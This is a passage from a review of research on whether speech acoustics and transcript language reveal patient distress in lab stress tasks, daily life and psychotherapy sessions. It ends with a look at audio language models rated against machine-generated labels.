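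Kappen, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress*, did ask people how they felt. They compared two unpleasant experiences in the same 66 healthy volunteers, most of them young men. On the first day, the volunteers played a computer ball game with what they believed were two other people, who gave them a fair share of the throws in one round and kept leaving them out in the next. On the second day, the volunteers did mental arithmetic, first with plain feedback and then under a tight time limit, with a display comparing their score with a group average. If they were still behind after several levels, the experimenter told them that their data might be unusable. After each round, they described a screenshot of the task aloud and rated their feelings from 0 to 100.

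The table gives the change from the neutral round to the unpleasant one as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Left out of the ball game | Arithmetic under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings (self-report) | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Stress (self-report) | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Skin conductance responses (a sign of physical arousal) | 0.29 | 0.72 |
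| Average f0 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Voiced stretches per second (a stand-in for speech rate) | 0.09 | 1.03 |
| Jitter | −0.24 | −0.62 |

All the changes during the arithmetic were statistically significant. In the ball game, only the rise in negative feelings was.

Both experiences made people feel worse by a similar amount, but only the arithmetic clearly changed how they spoke. Kappen and colleagues conclude that speech changes with stress that affects the body, but not with a bad mood alone. If they are right, software that relies on the voice could miss much of the distress in a therapy session.

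One experiment can't settle whether the voice shows how distressed a person feels. Being left out of the ball game raised negative feelings by only about 5 points out of 100, and real grief might well affect the voice. For the ball game, the 95% confidence interval for the change in f0 runs from −0.20 to 0.50 (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data), so a moderate rise is still possible. The arithmetic raised both felt stress and skin conductance, so it is impossible to tell which of the two any changes in the voice were related to. Many participants also tried to solve the sum in the screenshot aloud, which may have affected how fast they spoke.

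In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, pitch and felt arousal moved in opposite directions. Kappen, van der Donckt and colleagues (2022), in *Acoustic speech features in social comparison*, gave people reasoning puzzles and had them read a text aloud at intervals. The feedback first showed participants doing as well as other people, then falling further and further behind. Under the bad feedback, their pitch (f0) rose (*d* = 0.65), their hearts sped up more and they reported feeling worse, but they rated themselves as less aroused than before. The bad feedback always came second, so they may just have been tired. Either way, software that treated their higher pitch as a sign of higher felt arousal would have been wrong.

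### Voice, body and feeling

The body's stress response often doesn't match how stressed a person feels. *Coping with Stress in Athletes* cites an analysis of studies that used the Trier Social Stress Test, in which volunteers speak in public and do mental arithmetic. Only about a quarter of the studies found a significant correlation between how stressed people felt and their level of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. So even a voice measure that tracked the body's stress response perfectly could be a poor guide to how the speaker feels.

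The voice doesn't seem to track cortisol very closely either. Menne, Lindsay and colleagues (2025), in *Voice as objective biomarker of stress*, had 43 healthy adults hold a hand in ice-cold water while they believed a camera was filming them. Another 39 used warm water, with no mention of a camera. Everyone read the same 20 sentences aloud before and after. In the cold-water group, cortisol and self-rated anger both rose, but changes in cortisol correlated only weakly with changes in the voice. The strongest correlation was with loudness, at −0.18, and there was no significant correlation with average pitch. Although the group as a whole got louder, the people with the biggest rises in cortisol tended to be those whose loudness rose least.

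Menne and colleagues also tested whether software could tell from changes in people's voices which group they had been in. The best area under the curve (AUC) was 0.55, meaning the software had a 55% chance of scoring a randomly chosen person from the cold-water group higher than one from the warm-water group. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the researchers worked for a speech-analysis company, so they had no obvious reason to want a weak result. However, participants read set sentences, which leave little room for expression, and free speech might give better results.

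The women in Opladen and colleagues' mirror experiment spoke freely, and about a subject that upsets many people. Their average f0 was 204.7 Hz when they described the neutral pictures and 209.1 Hz when they talked about their bodies (*d* = 0.46). This rise of about 0.4 semitones was almost the same as in the arithmetic task. The women's usual pitch varied much more than this from one woman to another, with a standard deviation of about 20 Hz, so software without a recording of a woman's normal voice could not have detected the change.

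The rise in pitch correlated with reported arousal (0.30) and with how pleasant the women felt (−0.34). It did not correlate significantly with the rise in heart rate or with how dissatisfied the women felt with their bodies (both around 0.15), though body dissatisfaction is the distress that a therapist using this exercise would most want to know about. Measures of how much a woman's pitch varied, such as its range, did not correlate with any of these.

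A sample of 73 is too small for those null results to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.30 runs from about 0.08 to 0.50, and for 0.15 from about −0.08 to 0.37. These intervals overlap, so pitch may have followed heart rate about as closely as it followed felt arousal. However, Opladen and colleagues removed coughs, laughter and background noise by hand and averaged pitch over several minutes, so they tested pitch under more favorable conditions than those of live use.

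### Voice messages from daily life

The strongest test of whether speech reflects felt emotion took place outside the laboratory. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,285 voice messages from 934 psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin. Three times a day for three weeks in 2018, an app asked the students to rate how content and how sad they felt, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very much), and their energy, from 0 to 4. It then asked them to describe their situation, thoughts and feelings aloud. The messages averaged 25 seconds of speech and 57 words.

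The students sent 21,027 messages. Koch and colleagues dropped 5,431 that had fewer than ten words or less than five seconds of speech, and another 3,311 in which software detected a second speaker. Dropping the short messages makes sense for a study of speech, but it may have excluded some that were short because the student felt too low to say much.

A statistical model then estimated the students' ratings from four kinds of input, separately and together. Two came from the transcript. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) counted words in 99 categories, such as sadness and health, and the language model RoBERTa turned each transcript into 1,024 numbers. The other two came from the sound. One was the 88 standard eGeMAPS measurements, and the other was 1,024 numbers from a version of wav2vec 2.0 with extra training on emotional speech. Koch and colleagues always tested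 the model on messages from students whose data they had not used to train it.

The results are reported as Spearman's *ρ*, a correlation calculated from ranks. It measures how well the model ordered the messages, for example from least to most sad.

| Input | Contentment | Sadness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Transcript, RoBERTa | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
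| Transcript, LIWC word counts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Sound, wav2vec 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sound, eGeMAPS | 0.15 | none | 0.11 |

The eGeMAPS measurements of pitch, loudness and voice quality were poor predictors. For sadness, they helped the model so little that it gave practically the same estimate for every message, which made it impossible to calculate a correlation.

wav2vec 2.0 did much better, but this may not be because of tone of voice. Its numbers also contain information about the words, which Koch and colleagues think is the likely reason that it came close to the transcript. If tone had added much to the words, the model with all four inputs should have been well ahead of RoBERTa alone. It was ahead by 0.01 for contentment and sadness, and by 0.03 for energy.

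The prompt probably made the students' words more informative, since people who have just been told to describe their feelings tend to say something about them. They did not have to name an emotion for the model to detect it. When Koch and colleagues masked words such as "happy" and "angry" in the transcripts, RoBERTa's correlations fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Talk of tiredness and illness was associated with low energy, and words such as "hope" and "wish" with lower contentment. A text model has very little evidence of distress when a patient says "I'm fine" and means the opposite.

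The recording conditions probably made the voice measurements less accurate. Students recorded on their own phones, at different distances and in different places, and the researchers did not filter out the noise. Differences between microphones could easily have hidden small differences in pitch or voice quality. A clinic with one fixed microphone per room might estimate distress more accurately from the same 88 measurements. It could also compare each patient's voice with how that patient usually sounds, whereas this model was tested on students whose voices were not in its training data.

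Sadness was the hardest of the three feelings to estimate, perhaps because the model had few examples of strong sadness to learn from. The average rating was 0.49 on the scale from 0 to 3. Koch and colleagues suggest that people may also express sadness through subtle cues or silence. Because the data included so little strong sadness, the results don't show how well the method would work with very distressed patients.

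### What a correlation of 0.24 means for one person

A correlation of 0.24 can be useful in research. With thousands of messages, it might be enough to show that students are sadder on average in exam weeks, but it is not much help in judging how sad one person is from one message.

The model's estimates account for only about 6% of the variation in sadness (0.24 squared), so they hardly narrow down how sad someone is. The standard deviation of the students' sadness ratings was 0.75. Treating 0.24 as an ordinary correlation, the standard deviation that remains after taking the model's estimate into account is

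$$0.75 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.24^2} \approx 0.73.$$

Suppose a therapist has messages from two people and assumes that the person with the higher score is sadder. If scores and feelings both follow bell curves, she will be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if she guessed at random.

Or suppose a clinic collects 100 messages and follows up the 20 with the highest scores, hoping to reach the 20 saddest people. On the same assumption, about six of those 20 would be among the saddest, compared with four if the clinic had chosen at random. The other 14 or so would be false alarms, and the clinic would miss about 14 of the 20 saddest people.

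The true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.24, because a single rating is an imprecise measure of how sad someone is. If the students' ratings had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means perfectly repeatable, the correlation with their actual sadness would be 0.24 / √0.6, or about 0.31. At that correlation, the clinic would find about seven of the 20.

### Changes in one person over time

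Some students are sadder than others in general, and the 0.24 may partly reflect those lasting differences. But a therapist usually wants to know whether a patient's distress has changed. Li, Maddala and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, studied such changes in 289 students over an average of 49 days. The students recorded a voice journal about three times a week and chose emojis each day to show their mood, and the researchers compared each recording with the same student's average.

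On days when students were in a negative mood, their voices tended to be lower in pitch and quieter than usual, the opposite of what happens in most laboratory stress experiments. This may be because two-thirds of the negative entries were for low-energy states such as sad, lonely or tired, and only a third for states such as anxious or angry. But if low energy fully explained the result, pitch or loudness should also have varied with the students' arousal, and no vocal feature did. Li, Maddala and colleagues think emojis may be a poor way to measure arousal.

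Software that treated a rise in pitch as a sign of distress would have tended to give wrong results for these students. The effect was also small. Students chose a negative emoji first in 48% of entries. For a student who did so at that average rate, speaking one standard deviation below their usual pitch would raise the chance of a negative mood to about 54%.

Comparing students with one another was even less informative, since those with lower or quieter voices than their peers were not significantly more likely to be in a negative mood. This supports measuring each patient against their own baseline. The study did not test whether voice could predict mood in new recordings, and some of its authors work for Pandora Bio, the company behind the app.

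### Software that learns from listeners

Koch and colleagues trained their model on what the students said they felt. Most speech emotion recognition software learns from listeners' ratings instead, so it may do worse at estimating felt emotion. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured how much worse. They trained models on podcast clips that listeners had rated for arousal and valence, and tested the models on 273 monologues of about two minutes each, whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. They report agreement as a concordance correlation coefficient, which works like *r* but also falls if the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

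Predictions from a model that used only the sound matched listeners' ratings of arousal moderately well (0.48) but hardly matched the speakers' own ratings (0.03). For valence, agreement fell from 0.42 with listeners' ratings to 0.26 with speakers' ratings. Models that used the transcript matched speakers' valence ratings slightly better, at just over 0.30. The software does not fully explain the low agreement with speakers, because human listeners' ratings of short segments also matched speakers' ratings poorly, with no agreement on arousal (−0.04) and only 0.30 on valence.

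Listeners can sometimes hear that a person is stressed. In Paulmann, Furnes and colleagues (2016), *How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody*, listeners rated sentences from five women who had just done difficult mental arithmetic as more stressed than sentences from four women who had not. The two groups' average pitch did not differ significantly, so the listeners may have been using other cues. But with only nine speakers, they may also have been responding to differences in how the women normally sound.

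El-Tawil and colleagues found much better agreement when people talked about something that mattered to them. They had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, rate the personal significance of each monologue from 1 to 5, and checked a tenth of its ratings for obvious errors. Agreement between gpt-oss-20B's estimates of valence and the speakers' ratings was 0.8 for the most significant monologues and near zero for the least significant. This is encouraging for therapy, where patients spend much of the time on things that matter to them. But gpt-oss-20B worked from transcripts, so the result is evidence for the value of patients' words, not their tone of voice.

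## What has been found in recordings of real therapy?

In recordings of real therapy, researchers have found modest links between how patients speak and how well they are doing. Patients whose voices or words follow certain patterns tend to feel better after a session or improve more over the whole treatment. But many samples are small, and the researchers compared the recordings with questionnaires or interviews that cover a session, a week or longer. None of them tested whether a patient whose voice rises at a particular moment is distressed at that moment.

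### How arousal rises and falls during a session

Studies of therapy recordings mostly measure vocal arousal, and they usually focus more on how it changes than on how high it is. *Intrapersonal and interpersonal vocal affect dynamics during psychotherapy* (Paz, Rafaeli and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens after a speaker's vocal arousal departs from its usual level. The team used software to extract 21,133 arousal values from 279 sessions, about 76 per session, with 30 patients and 24 therapists. Co-author Shrikanth Narayanan had earlier helped to build the rule-based arousal rating.

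A simple model of this kind assumes that two forces act on the patient's arousal. One pulls it back towards the patient's own baseline, and the other pulls it towards the therapist's current level:

$$x_{t+1} - x_t = a\,(b - x_t) + c\,(y_t - x_t).$$

Here *x* is the patient's arousal, *b* is her baseline, *y* is the therapist's arousal, and *a* and *c* are the strengths of the pulls toward *b* and *y*. Suppose *a* is 0.3, *c* is 0.1, and the patient's baseline is 0.1. If she is at 0.5 while talking about her sister and the therapist is at 0.2, her arousal changes by −0.12 − 0.03 = −0.15, so the next reading is 0.35.

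Paz and colleagues found that patients and therapists both tended to return to their own baselines, and that each had a dampening effect on the other. Some return to baseline would be expected from random measurement error alone. If a cough makes the software overestimate arousal in one turn, the next reading will probably be lower, even if the patient feels the same. If the readings were pure noise, the next one would be at the baseline on average, whatever the current one was, and the model would give *a* = 1, a complete return in a single step. Diarization errors can also create a false pull between speakers, because a patient turn that contains some of the therapist's speech will give a reading closer to the therapist's. It is therefore more informative to ask whether the strength of a pull is related to anything else, such as how the patient feels afterwards.

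*Dampening versus amplification* (2025) analysed 9,324 arousal values from 137 sessions in which nine therapists treated 30 patients for depression. The patients filled in the Outcome Rating Scale before and after each session. Their well-being improved more in sessions where their arousal moved more strongly towards the therapist's level. Improvement was not linked to how strongly patients' arousal moved towards their own baseline, or to the corresponding movements in the therapists' arousal. The link with the therapist's level appeared mainly in sessions where the patient's arousal fell overall, and the researchers found none in sessions where it rose.

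The measurements don't show that the therapists calmed their patients down and that this helped, though that may be what happened. Arousal can fall because an upset patient has settled or because an interested one has grown tired. A patient's arousal can also be pulled up towards the therapist's, if a withdrawn patient becomes livelier in response to an animated therapist. Patients who already feel that a session is going well may start to match the therapist's manner, in which case the good session would explain the pull. The outcome form normally covers the time since the last session, so a change within an hour may partly reflect relief or politeness.

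Patients and therapists seem to influence each other's voices. In 227 recordings of motivational interviewing, therapists' pitch became steadier over sessions in which patients' pitch became more variable. Patients' arousal rose more slowly when the therapist's arousal changed more, and therapists' arousal fell more slowly when the patient's arousal changed more. A patient's voice therefore depends partly on the therapist, and a distress estimate based only on the patient's turns does not account for this.

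Steadiness is not always a good sign. *Multimodal Analysis of Temporal Affective Variability Within Treatment for Depression* (2024) combines arousal from the voice with valence from facial expressions, 22,741 values in all. For each session, the researchers calculated how far the patient moved between one reading and the next:

$$\text{variability} = \text{average of } \left[(\text{change in arousal})^2 + (\text{change in valence})^2\right].$$

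This measure depends on the order of the readings. For arousal alone, the series 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6 has a variability of 0.16, while 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 has a variability of 0.05, although both have the same average and spread.

Patients reported better outcomes after their more variable sessions, and patients who were more variable in general also had better session outcomes. Both results held after the researchers adjusted for average valence, so differences in how positive the sessions were don't fully explain them. Session outcomes also improved faster in treatments where variability grew. The researchers say they can't tell whether variability causes improvement. Because they estimated valence from the face, it is also unclear how much the voice contributed.

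If these findings hold up, a session with several sharp peaks in estimated distress might be a good one. A therapist who treated every peak as a problem could discourage the emotional range that went with better outcomes. But the two publications probably analyse the same recordings, since both have 137 sessions, 30 patients with depression and nine therapists. They therefore provide weaker evidence than two independent studies would, and anything unusual about those 30 patients would affect both results.

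### Predicting improvement from the first session

A prediction that covered the whole treatment would be more useful to a therapist. In *The Prognostic Role of Emotion Regulation Dynamics*, Bar-Sella, Nof and colleagues (2023) tried to make one from the first sessions of 52 patients with depression. Most of the patients came from a trial at the University of Haifa that compared two 16-session treatments. Therapists used the same manual for both, but in one (supportive–expressive treatment) they also worked on the patient's emotional responses to other people. Trained interviewers rated the patients' depression before every session, so the outcome didn't depend on a questionnaire alone.

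Bar-Sella and colleagues analysed 15 minutes of each first session, starting at the twentieth minute. They separated the speakers by hand, discarded overlapping speech and calculated the average f0 of each of the 6,780 turns. They then removed the general trend in each person's pitch and modelled what was left:

$$p_{t+1} = \varphi\,p_t + \gamma\,q_t + \text{error},$$

where *p* is how far the patient's pitch is from its trend and *q* is the same for the therapist. If *φ* is 0.4 and the patient speaks 10 Hz above her trend, the model expects her to be 4 Hz above it in her next turn, apart from any influence from the therapist.

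Patients with a higher *φ* improved less over the 16 weeks, though the effect was fairly small (standardised coefficient 0.26). The effect was larger in patients who received the purely supportive treatment, so Bar-Sella and colleagues suggested that voice measurements might one day help match patients with treatments.

They interpret a high *φ* as poor emotion regulation, and say these patients' arousal increased more. But they had removed the trends, so *φ* mainly measures how long a departure from the trend lasts. A patient's pitch could stay high for several turns because she can't calm down, or because she is telling a long, funny story. The average *φ* across all patients did not differ significantly from zero, so a high-pitched turn was usually little help in predicting the pitch of the next one.

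The therapist's influence on the patient's pitch did not predict improvement. This is nearly the reverse of the result in *Dampening versus amplification*, where the pull towards the therapist mattered but the return to the patient's own baseline did not. Both findings could be true, because one concerns well-being after a single session and the other concerns depression over months. Bar-Sella and colleagues also point out that patient and therapist hardly know each other in a first session. They cite earlier studies in which a therapist's steadying influence was associated with a stronger emotional bond and with patients finding exposure exercises more plausible. However, the samples are so small that chance could explain the disagreement just as well.

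To check their results, Bar-Sella and colleagues added 14 patients whose turns a diarization program had separated. The same pattern appeared in the combined group of 66, but 52 of those were the original patients, so this doesn't show that the pattern would appear in the 14 new patients alone.

The researchers had to leave out 40 of the trial's 100 patients in active treatment because the sound did not meet the recommended standard, which is a warning to anyone planning to use such measurements routinely. They also limited f0 to between 75 and 300 Hz, the normal range of adult speech. A woman who is crying or shouting can go above 300 Hz, so the limit may have removed some of the most emotional speech.

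### Speech and improvement in anxious children

*Speech-Derived Digital Markers of Treatment Response and Improvement Trajectories in Pediatric Anxiety* (Zhang, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher accuracy. The study used 603 recordings of 60 children and teenagers, aged 7 to 17, who were receiving 12 sessions of exposure-based CBT. Independent evaluators rated the children's anxiety at sessions 1, 6, 9 and 12. Zhang and colleagues trained software to identify whether a child's anxiety score had fallen by at least 30% between two of these sessions.

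For pairs of sessions that began with session 1, the best model used speech from that first session and reached an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 would be guessing. For pairs later in treatment, the best AUC was 0.86, but that model used speech from the later session of each pair, so it was detecting improvement that had already happened rather than forecasting it.

Both figures are probably too high. Zhang and colleagues tried 1,728 combinations of features, algorithms and testing methods for each kind of pair and reported the best. They tested each model on data it had not been trained on, but had no separate group of children for testing the best combinations. With so many attempts and so few children, some combinations will do well by luck.

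One of Zhang and colleagues' testing methods also held back pairs of sessions rather than whole children. A model could then learn that a child had improved by session 9 and use this to predict that the same child had improved by session 12. The researchers also tested models on children whose data they had left out entirely, and report that results were consistent across the methods, so this flaw can't fully explain the models' performance.

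By session 6, 22% of the children had improved, compared with 46% by sessions 9 and 12. Assuming similar numbers of children at each point, a model using only the session number would have an AUC of about 0.61. The speech model's 0.82 is higher, but part of its performance could reflect how late in treatment each session was, rather than signs of improvement in the voice.

Children who improved tended to speak at a higher pitch, more loudly and with a more varied voice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these children may have been more expressive or more engaged in the therapy. In the laboratory, higher pitch is the most consistent vocal sign of stress, so software built on that research would have tended to rate the improving children as more distressed. Age may also have affected the results, because younger children have higher voices and the model worked better for them (an AUC of 0.93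 up to age 11, against 0.80 from age 12).

Language features contributed little, but the comparison with voice features was unfair. Zhang and colleagues measured the voice from the child's speech alone and took the language features from the whole transcript, including what therapists and parents said. Some exposure exercises, such as sitting alone in the dark or reading a neutral passage aloud to other people, also involved hardly any conversation.

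Zhang and colleagues then used the speech model to draw a curve of improvement across all 12 sessions. At the sessions where evaluators had rated the children, the curve differed from the true share of improved children by an average of 1.9 percentage points, but close agreement was expected because the method also used those true shares as an input.

### Rating emotion in transcripts

Studies of transcripts are generally larger than studies of sound, partly because transcripts of many sessions already exist. Tanana, Dembe and colleagues (2016), in *Is Sentiment in Movies the Same as Sentiment in Psychotherapy?*, sampled 97,497 utterances of roughly one sentence each from a published collection of 2,354 sessions. Online workers rated each utterance on a five-point scale from negative to positive. They saw only the text, in random order, without the preceding conversation.

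Even people found this hard. When 75 workers rated the same 100 utterances, their intraclass correlation was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed widely about "see I don't need any therapy", which was most often rated neutral, though some workers took it as good news and others as bad. Someone who heard the speaker's voice might have been able to tell which was meant.

Tanana, Dembe and colleagues reduced the ratings to negative, neutral and positive for the software, and tested each model on 19,498 utterances that they had not used to train it. In *How do you feel?*, Tanana, Soma and colleagues (2021) later used the same ratings to train BERT, a language model that uses the words around each word as context.

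| Method | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "neutral" | 0.59 | 0 |
| Neural network trained on movie reviews | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| LIWC word counts (2021 study) | not given | 0.25 |
| Single words, trained on therapy | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| BERT, trained on therapy (2021 study) | not given | 0.48 |

About 59% of the utterances were neutral, so the model based on single words was hardly more accurate than one that labeled every utterance neutral. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows that the model had still learned something. The low score for the network trained on movie reviews also shows the risk of using software developed for other kinds of text, since a word like "scary" may be praise in a review.

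BERT's kappa of 0.48 is an advance and not far below the agreement among the human raters, although the two statistics aren't directly comparable. But it may overstate how well BERT would do with a new patient, because the researchers in the 2016 study divided the utterances at random, so sentences from the same session could end up in both the training and the test data. The ratings also covered therapists' speech, and they measured how negative a sentence was, not how distressed the speaker was. "My brother lost his job" is negative, but a patient might say it with concern, indifference or satisfaction.

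### Comparing transcripts with questionnaires

*The association of transformer-based sentiment analysis with symptom distress and deterioration* (Faust, Awad and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the emotion in a patient's words matches the distress that the patient reports. The study used 751 online sessions from a training clinic in California, with 94 patients and 11 therapists. Software separated and transcribed the speakers, and a person corrected the result. A language model related to BERT then scored each utterance from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), and the researchers averaged the patient's scores over each session, giving longer utterances more weight.

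The patients had filled in the OQ-45 before each session. The average sentiment of their language correlated with the total score at −0.31, so more distressed patients used somewhat more negative language. The two shared about 10% of their variation. The correlation was slightly stronger for the questions about symptoms (−0.34) and weaker for those about relationships (−0.20) and about work and other social roles (−0.19).

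Faust and colleagues' model was trained on general text, including the kind of movie reviews Tanana, Dembe and colleagues warned about. In one excerpt from the Faust study, a patient says she feels less overwhelmed since she began to pause and observe her feelings, and the software scores this as negative. It also gives a negative score to her remark that recent conversations in therapy have been eye-opening. Averaging over a session cancels out some of these errors, but a therapist looking at the score for one of these turns would get the wrong impression.

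The researchers also considered whether the software was only picking up the topic of conversation. If so, therapists' words should also have been more negative in sessions with distressed patients, but therapists' sentiment had almost no correlation with the OQ-45 (−0.02). This is useful evidence against this explanation, though therapists often respond to bad news with encouragement, which makes their language a poor guide to the topic.

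The clinic's routine may also have increased the agreement between the software and the questionnaire. Therapists had to look at the patient's OQ-45 results before each session and were trained in how to discuss them. A bad score could therefore lead to a conversation about the score, containing many negative words for the software to count. This source of agreement would be absent in a clinic without the questionnaire, where the software would be most useful.

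The 751 sessions also provide less information than 751 independent sessions would, because each patient contributed eight on average. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation would be −0.37 to −0.24 if every session were independent, and about −0.48 to −0.11 if each patient counted only once. Faust and colleagues repeated the analysis on 91 sessions from patients who had five or fewer sessions and got almost the same correlation (−0.32), which makes it less likely that a few long treatments produced the result. They did not report how closely sentiment followed changes in one patient's distress.

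Average sentiment differed among patients with different OQ-45 alert levels. Under one of the two methods for setting alerts, it was lowest for patients at the highest risk of a bad outcome, as one would hope, but under the other it was lowest for those at the second-highest risk level.

*Machine-Learning-Based Prediction of Client Distress From Session Recordings* describes a harder test with many more patients. The researchers used 2,630 recordings of 795 patients and 56 therapists to train and test a language model that predicted the symptoms a patient would report at one session from the transcript of the previous session. On test data kept separate from the training data, the correlation between predicted and reported symptoms was 0.32 (Spearman's *ρ*).

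This shows that the words of a session contain some information about how the patient will be doing at the next one, but a clinic may not need software to get that information, because the previous questionnaire is an obvious alternative. For the OQ-45, Faust and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.84 between scores from repeated testing. A clinic that assumed patients would score the same as last time might therefore do much better than 0.32. The model would be valuable if it predicted changes that the last questionnaire did not, or if patients had not filled one in.

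The strongest result from a large set of transcripts comes from a university clinic in Trier, Germany. Lalk, Targan and colleagues (2025), in *Employing large language models for emotion detection in psychotherapy transcripts*, used a language model to detect 28 emotions in 553 sessions with 124 patients. They averaged the results for each session and trained a second model to estimate the general distress that patients had reported on a short questionnaire beforehand. The estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with the reported distress in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the model on sessions left out of its training.

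On the questionnaire's scale from 1 to 4, the model's mean absolute error was 0.57. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 0.63 if the patients' scores followed a bell curve, so the practical gain was small despite the respectable correlation of 0.50. The correlation could also be lower for new patients if some people's transcripts were in both the training and the test data, since each patient contributed between four and five transcripts on average.

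Lalk and colleagues trained their emotion detector on Reddit comments translated into German. It labelled the question "And you're a psychologist, or what?" as curiosity, but Lalk and colleagues thought it sounded frustrated. That label would mislead a therapist who saw it on the screen, but the distress model could still use such labels because it only needed to learn which ones tended to go with higher scores.

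Most of these correlations mix differences among patients with changes in each patient. *Decoding emotions*, by Eberhardt, Schaffrath and colleagues, separates the two. According to Lalk and colleagues' summary of the results, patients who used more negative language than others had more severe symptoms, with a correlation of 0.66. Within patients, positive language and symptoms had a correlation of −0.29. The within-patient correlation is closer to what a therapist would need to track someone over time. Both figures come from only 79 observations, and Lalk and colleagues warn that they may not be stable. The two studies share five authors, so they may also share patients.

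Simpler methods have found weaker links. In *Using computerized text analysis to examine associations*, the number of positive emotion words in the first session accounted for about 8% of the differences in patients' distress at that session, and no other word count showed a significant link. A fall in the use of words such as "I" and "me" over treatment was associated with improvement, but accounted for only about 5% of the differences in improvement. *Systematic review of machine learning utilization within outpatient psychodynamic psychotherapy research* describes a model that used the topics discussed in 873 sessions with 58 patients to predict the patients' level of social functioning. Its accuracy was 75.6%, which is hard to judge without knowing how often the most common level occurred.

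How closely patients' words match their feelings may depend on how well they are doing. In *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Study Emotional Coherence in Psychotherapy*, Atzil-Slonim, Eliassaf and colleagues compared the emotions in patients' words with those the patients reported. According to Faust and colleagues, closer agreement on negative emotion went with better functioning. If so, software that works from words could be least accurate for the patients who are doing worst, and its average accuracy over all patients would not show this.

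### From whole sessions to single moments

Software can estimate the average distress in a session correctly and still get the changes within the session backwards. Suppose one patient's felt distress rises from 2 to 4 to 6 during a session, and another's rises from 5 to 7 to 9. If the software scores the first patient 6, 4 and 2, and the second 9, 7 and 5, its session averages are exactly right, at 4 and 7. A study that compared averages would find perfect agreement, even though the scores fell while both patients were becoming more upset. Real software is unlikely to be wrong so systematically, but the example shows why a correlation with the OQ-45, which covers the past week, can't establish that a live display would track changes within a session.

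The studies of sound are even further from testing such a display, because most of them examine patterns of arousal. A patient's voice can return quickly to its baseline, or move towards the therapist's, whether the arousal came from fear or from laughter. None of these studies asked patients how they felt when their arousal peaked.

Larger samples would reduce some of the uncertainty. With 30 patients, a correlation between two patient characteristics has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size will miss most modest effects and tend to exaggerate those it finds. Some samples are even smaller. *Acoustic analysis of clients' expression of self-compassion, self-criticism, and self-protection* (Bailey, Halamová and Vráblová, 2024) measured pitch and loudness in 12 commercially available therapy videos. Such videos show selected sessions, which may not sound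 much like routine therapy.

Studies of typed therapy have far more data. *Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes* (Brindle, Bonanno and colleagues, 2026) analysed messages from 12,043 patients on the online therapy platform Talkspace. The messages needed no transcription or speaker separation, but they included no voice to analyse.

Even with more recordings, researchers would need patients to rate particular moments, not just the whole session, to test live use. Patients could give these ratings aloud during the session, as some already do with the SUDS, or afterwards while listening to the recording. Rating during the session interrupts the conversation, and rating afterwards depends on memory, but either method would let researchers compare a distress estimate directly with what the patient felt at that point.

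## How well do audio language models rate distress in therapy talk?

The best audio language models are moderately good at ranking clips of therapy talk by how distressed the patient seems. Most do slightly better with a recording and a transcript than with the transcript alone. The main evidence is the CBT-Audio study by Hu and colleagues, which tested ten models turn by turn. But it scored the models against labels from another audio language model, and nobody in the recordings was a real patient.

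### How the clips got their labels

The 1,802 patient turns come from 96 educational videos on YouTube, about 20 hours in all. Actors, trainees or clinicians play the patients. Thirty-eight of the videos are parts of four long role-plays, so the set is less varied than 96 unrelated videos would be.

The labels use the five-point scale, from 1 (calm) to 5 (overwhelmed). Hu and colleagues used software to produce them, in four steps:

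1. GPT-audio 1.5, a commercial audio language model from OpenAI, received the sound of a patient turn and the text of the three turns before it. The prompt told it to describe how the patient felt in one or two sentences, using tone, pace and voice quality as evidence.
2. A second program, BGE-m3, converted the description into a vector. It gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It also converted the definitions of the five points on the scale.
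3. The researchers calculated how similar the description's vector *d* was to the vector *a* of each definition, and the most similar definition gave the score:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{d \cdot a}{\lVert d \rVert\,\lVert a \rVert}.$$

4. They ran the whole procedure three times and took the middle score as the label.

For the flat "I'm fine", GPT-audio might write that the patient feels subdued and a little uneasy. If the similarities to the five definitions were 0.61, 0.74, 0.68, 0.60 and 0.55, the score would be 2. If the other two runs gave 2 and 3, the label would be 2.

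The researchers based the labels on descriptions because GPT-audio used the scale poorly when they asked it for a number directly. Its ratings clustered at the low end, especially at 1. The descriptions produced a wider spread of labels, which makes it easier to tell good models from bad ones. But the same model's ratings of the same clips can suggest very different levels of patient distress, depending on the method. The wider spread isn't necessarily more accurate, since people in teaching videos may be calm most of the time.

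The prompt may also have influenced the labels. Its two examples of good descriptions included a patient "struggling to maintain composure" and one who is "calm and at ease". These phrases closely match the definitions of labels 4 and 1, so whenever GPT-audio repeated one, it would probably also give the matching label.

The three runs gave ratings within one point of each other on 94.3% of turns, so the procedure is fairly repeatable. However, all three runs could have made the same mistakes.

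### How the labels compare with expert ratings

The five experts rated 194 clips from eight of the videos. They had the audio, the transcript and the preceding conversation, but did not see the labels or one another's ratings. Their agreement was only moderate, and any two of them gave the same rating to about half the clips.

Hu and colleagues compared the median of the experts' ratings for each clip with the label. The two were within one point of each other on 81.4% of clips, with a mean absolute error of 0.856 and a rank correlation of 0.434. Individual experts' correlations with the labels ranged from 0.248 to 0.527.

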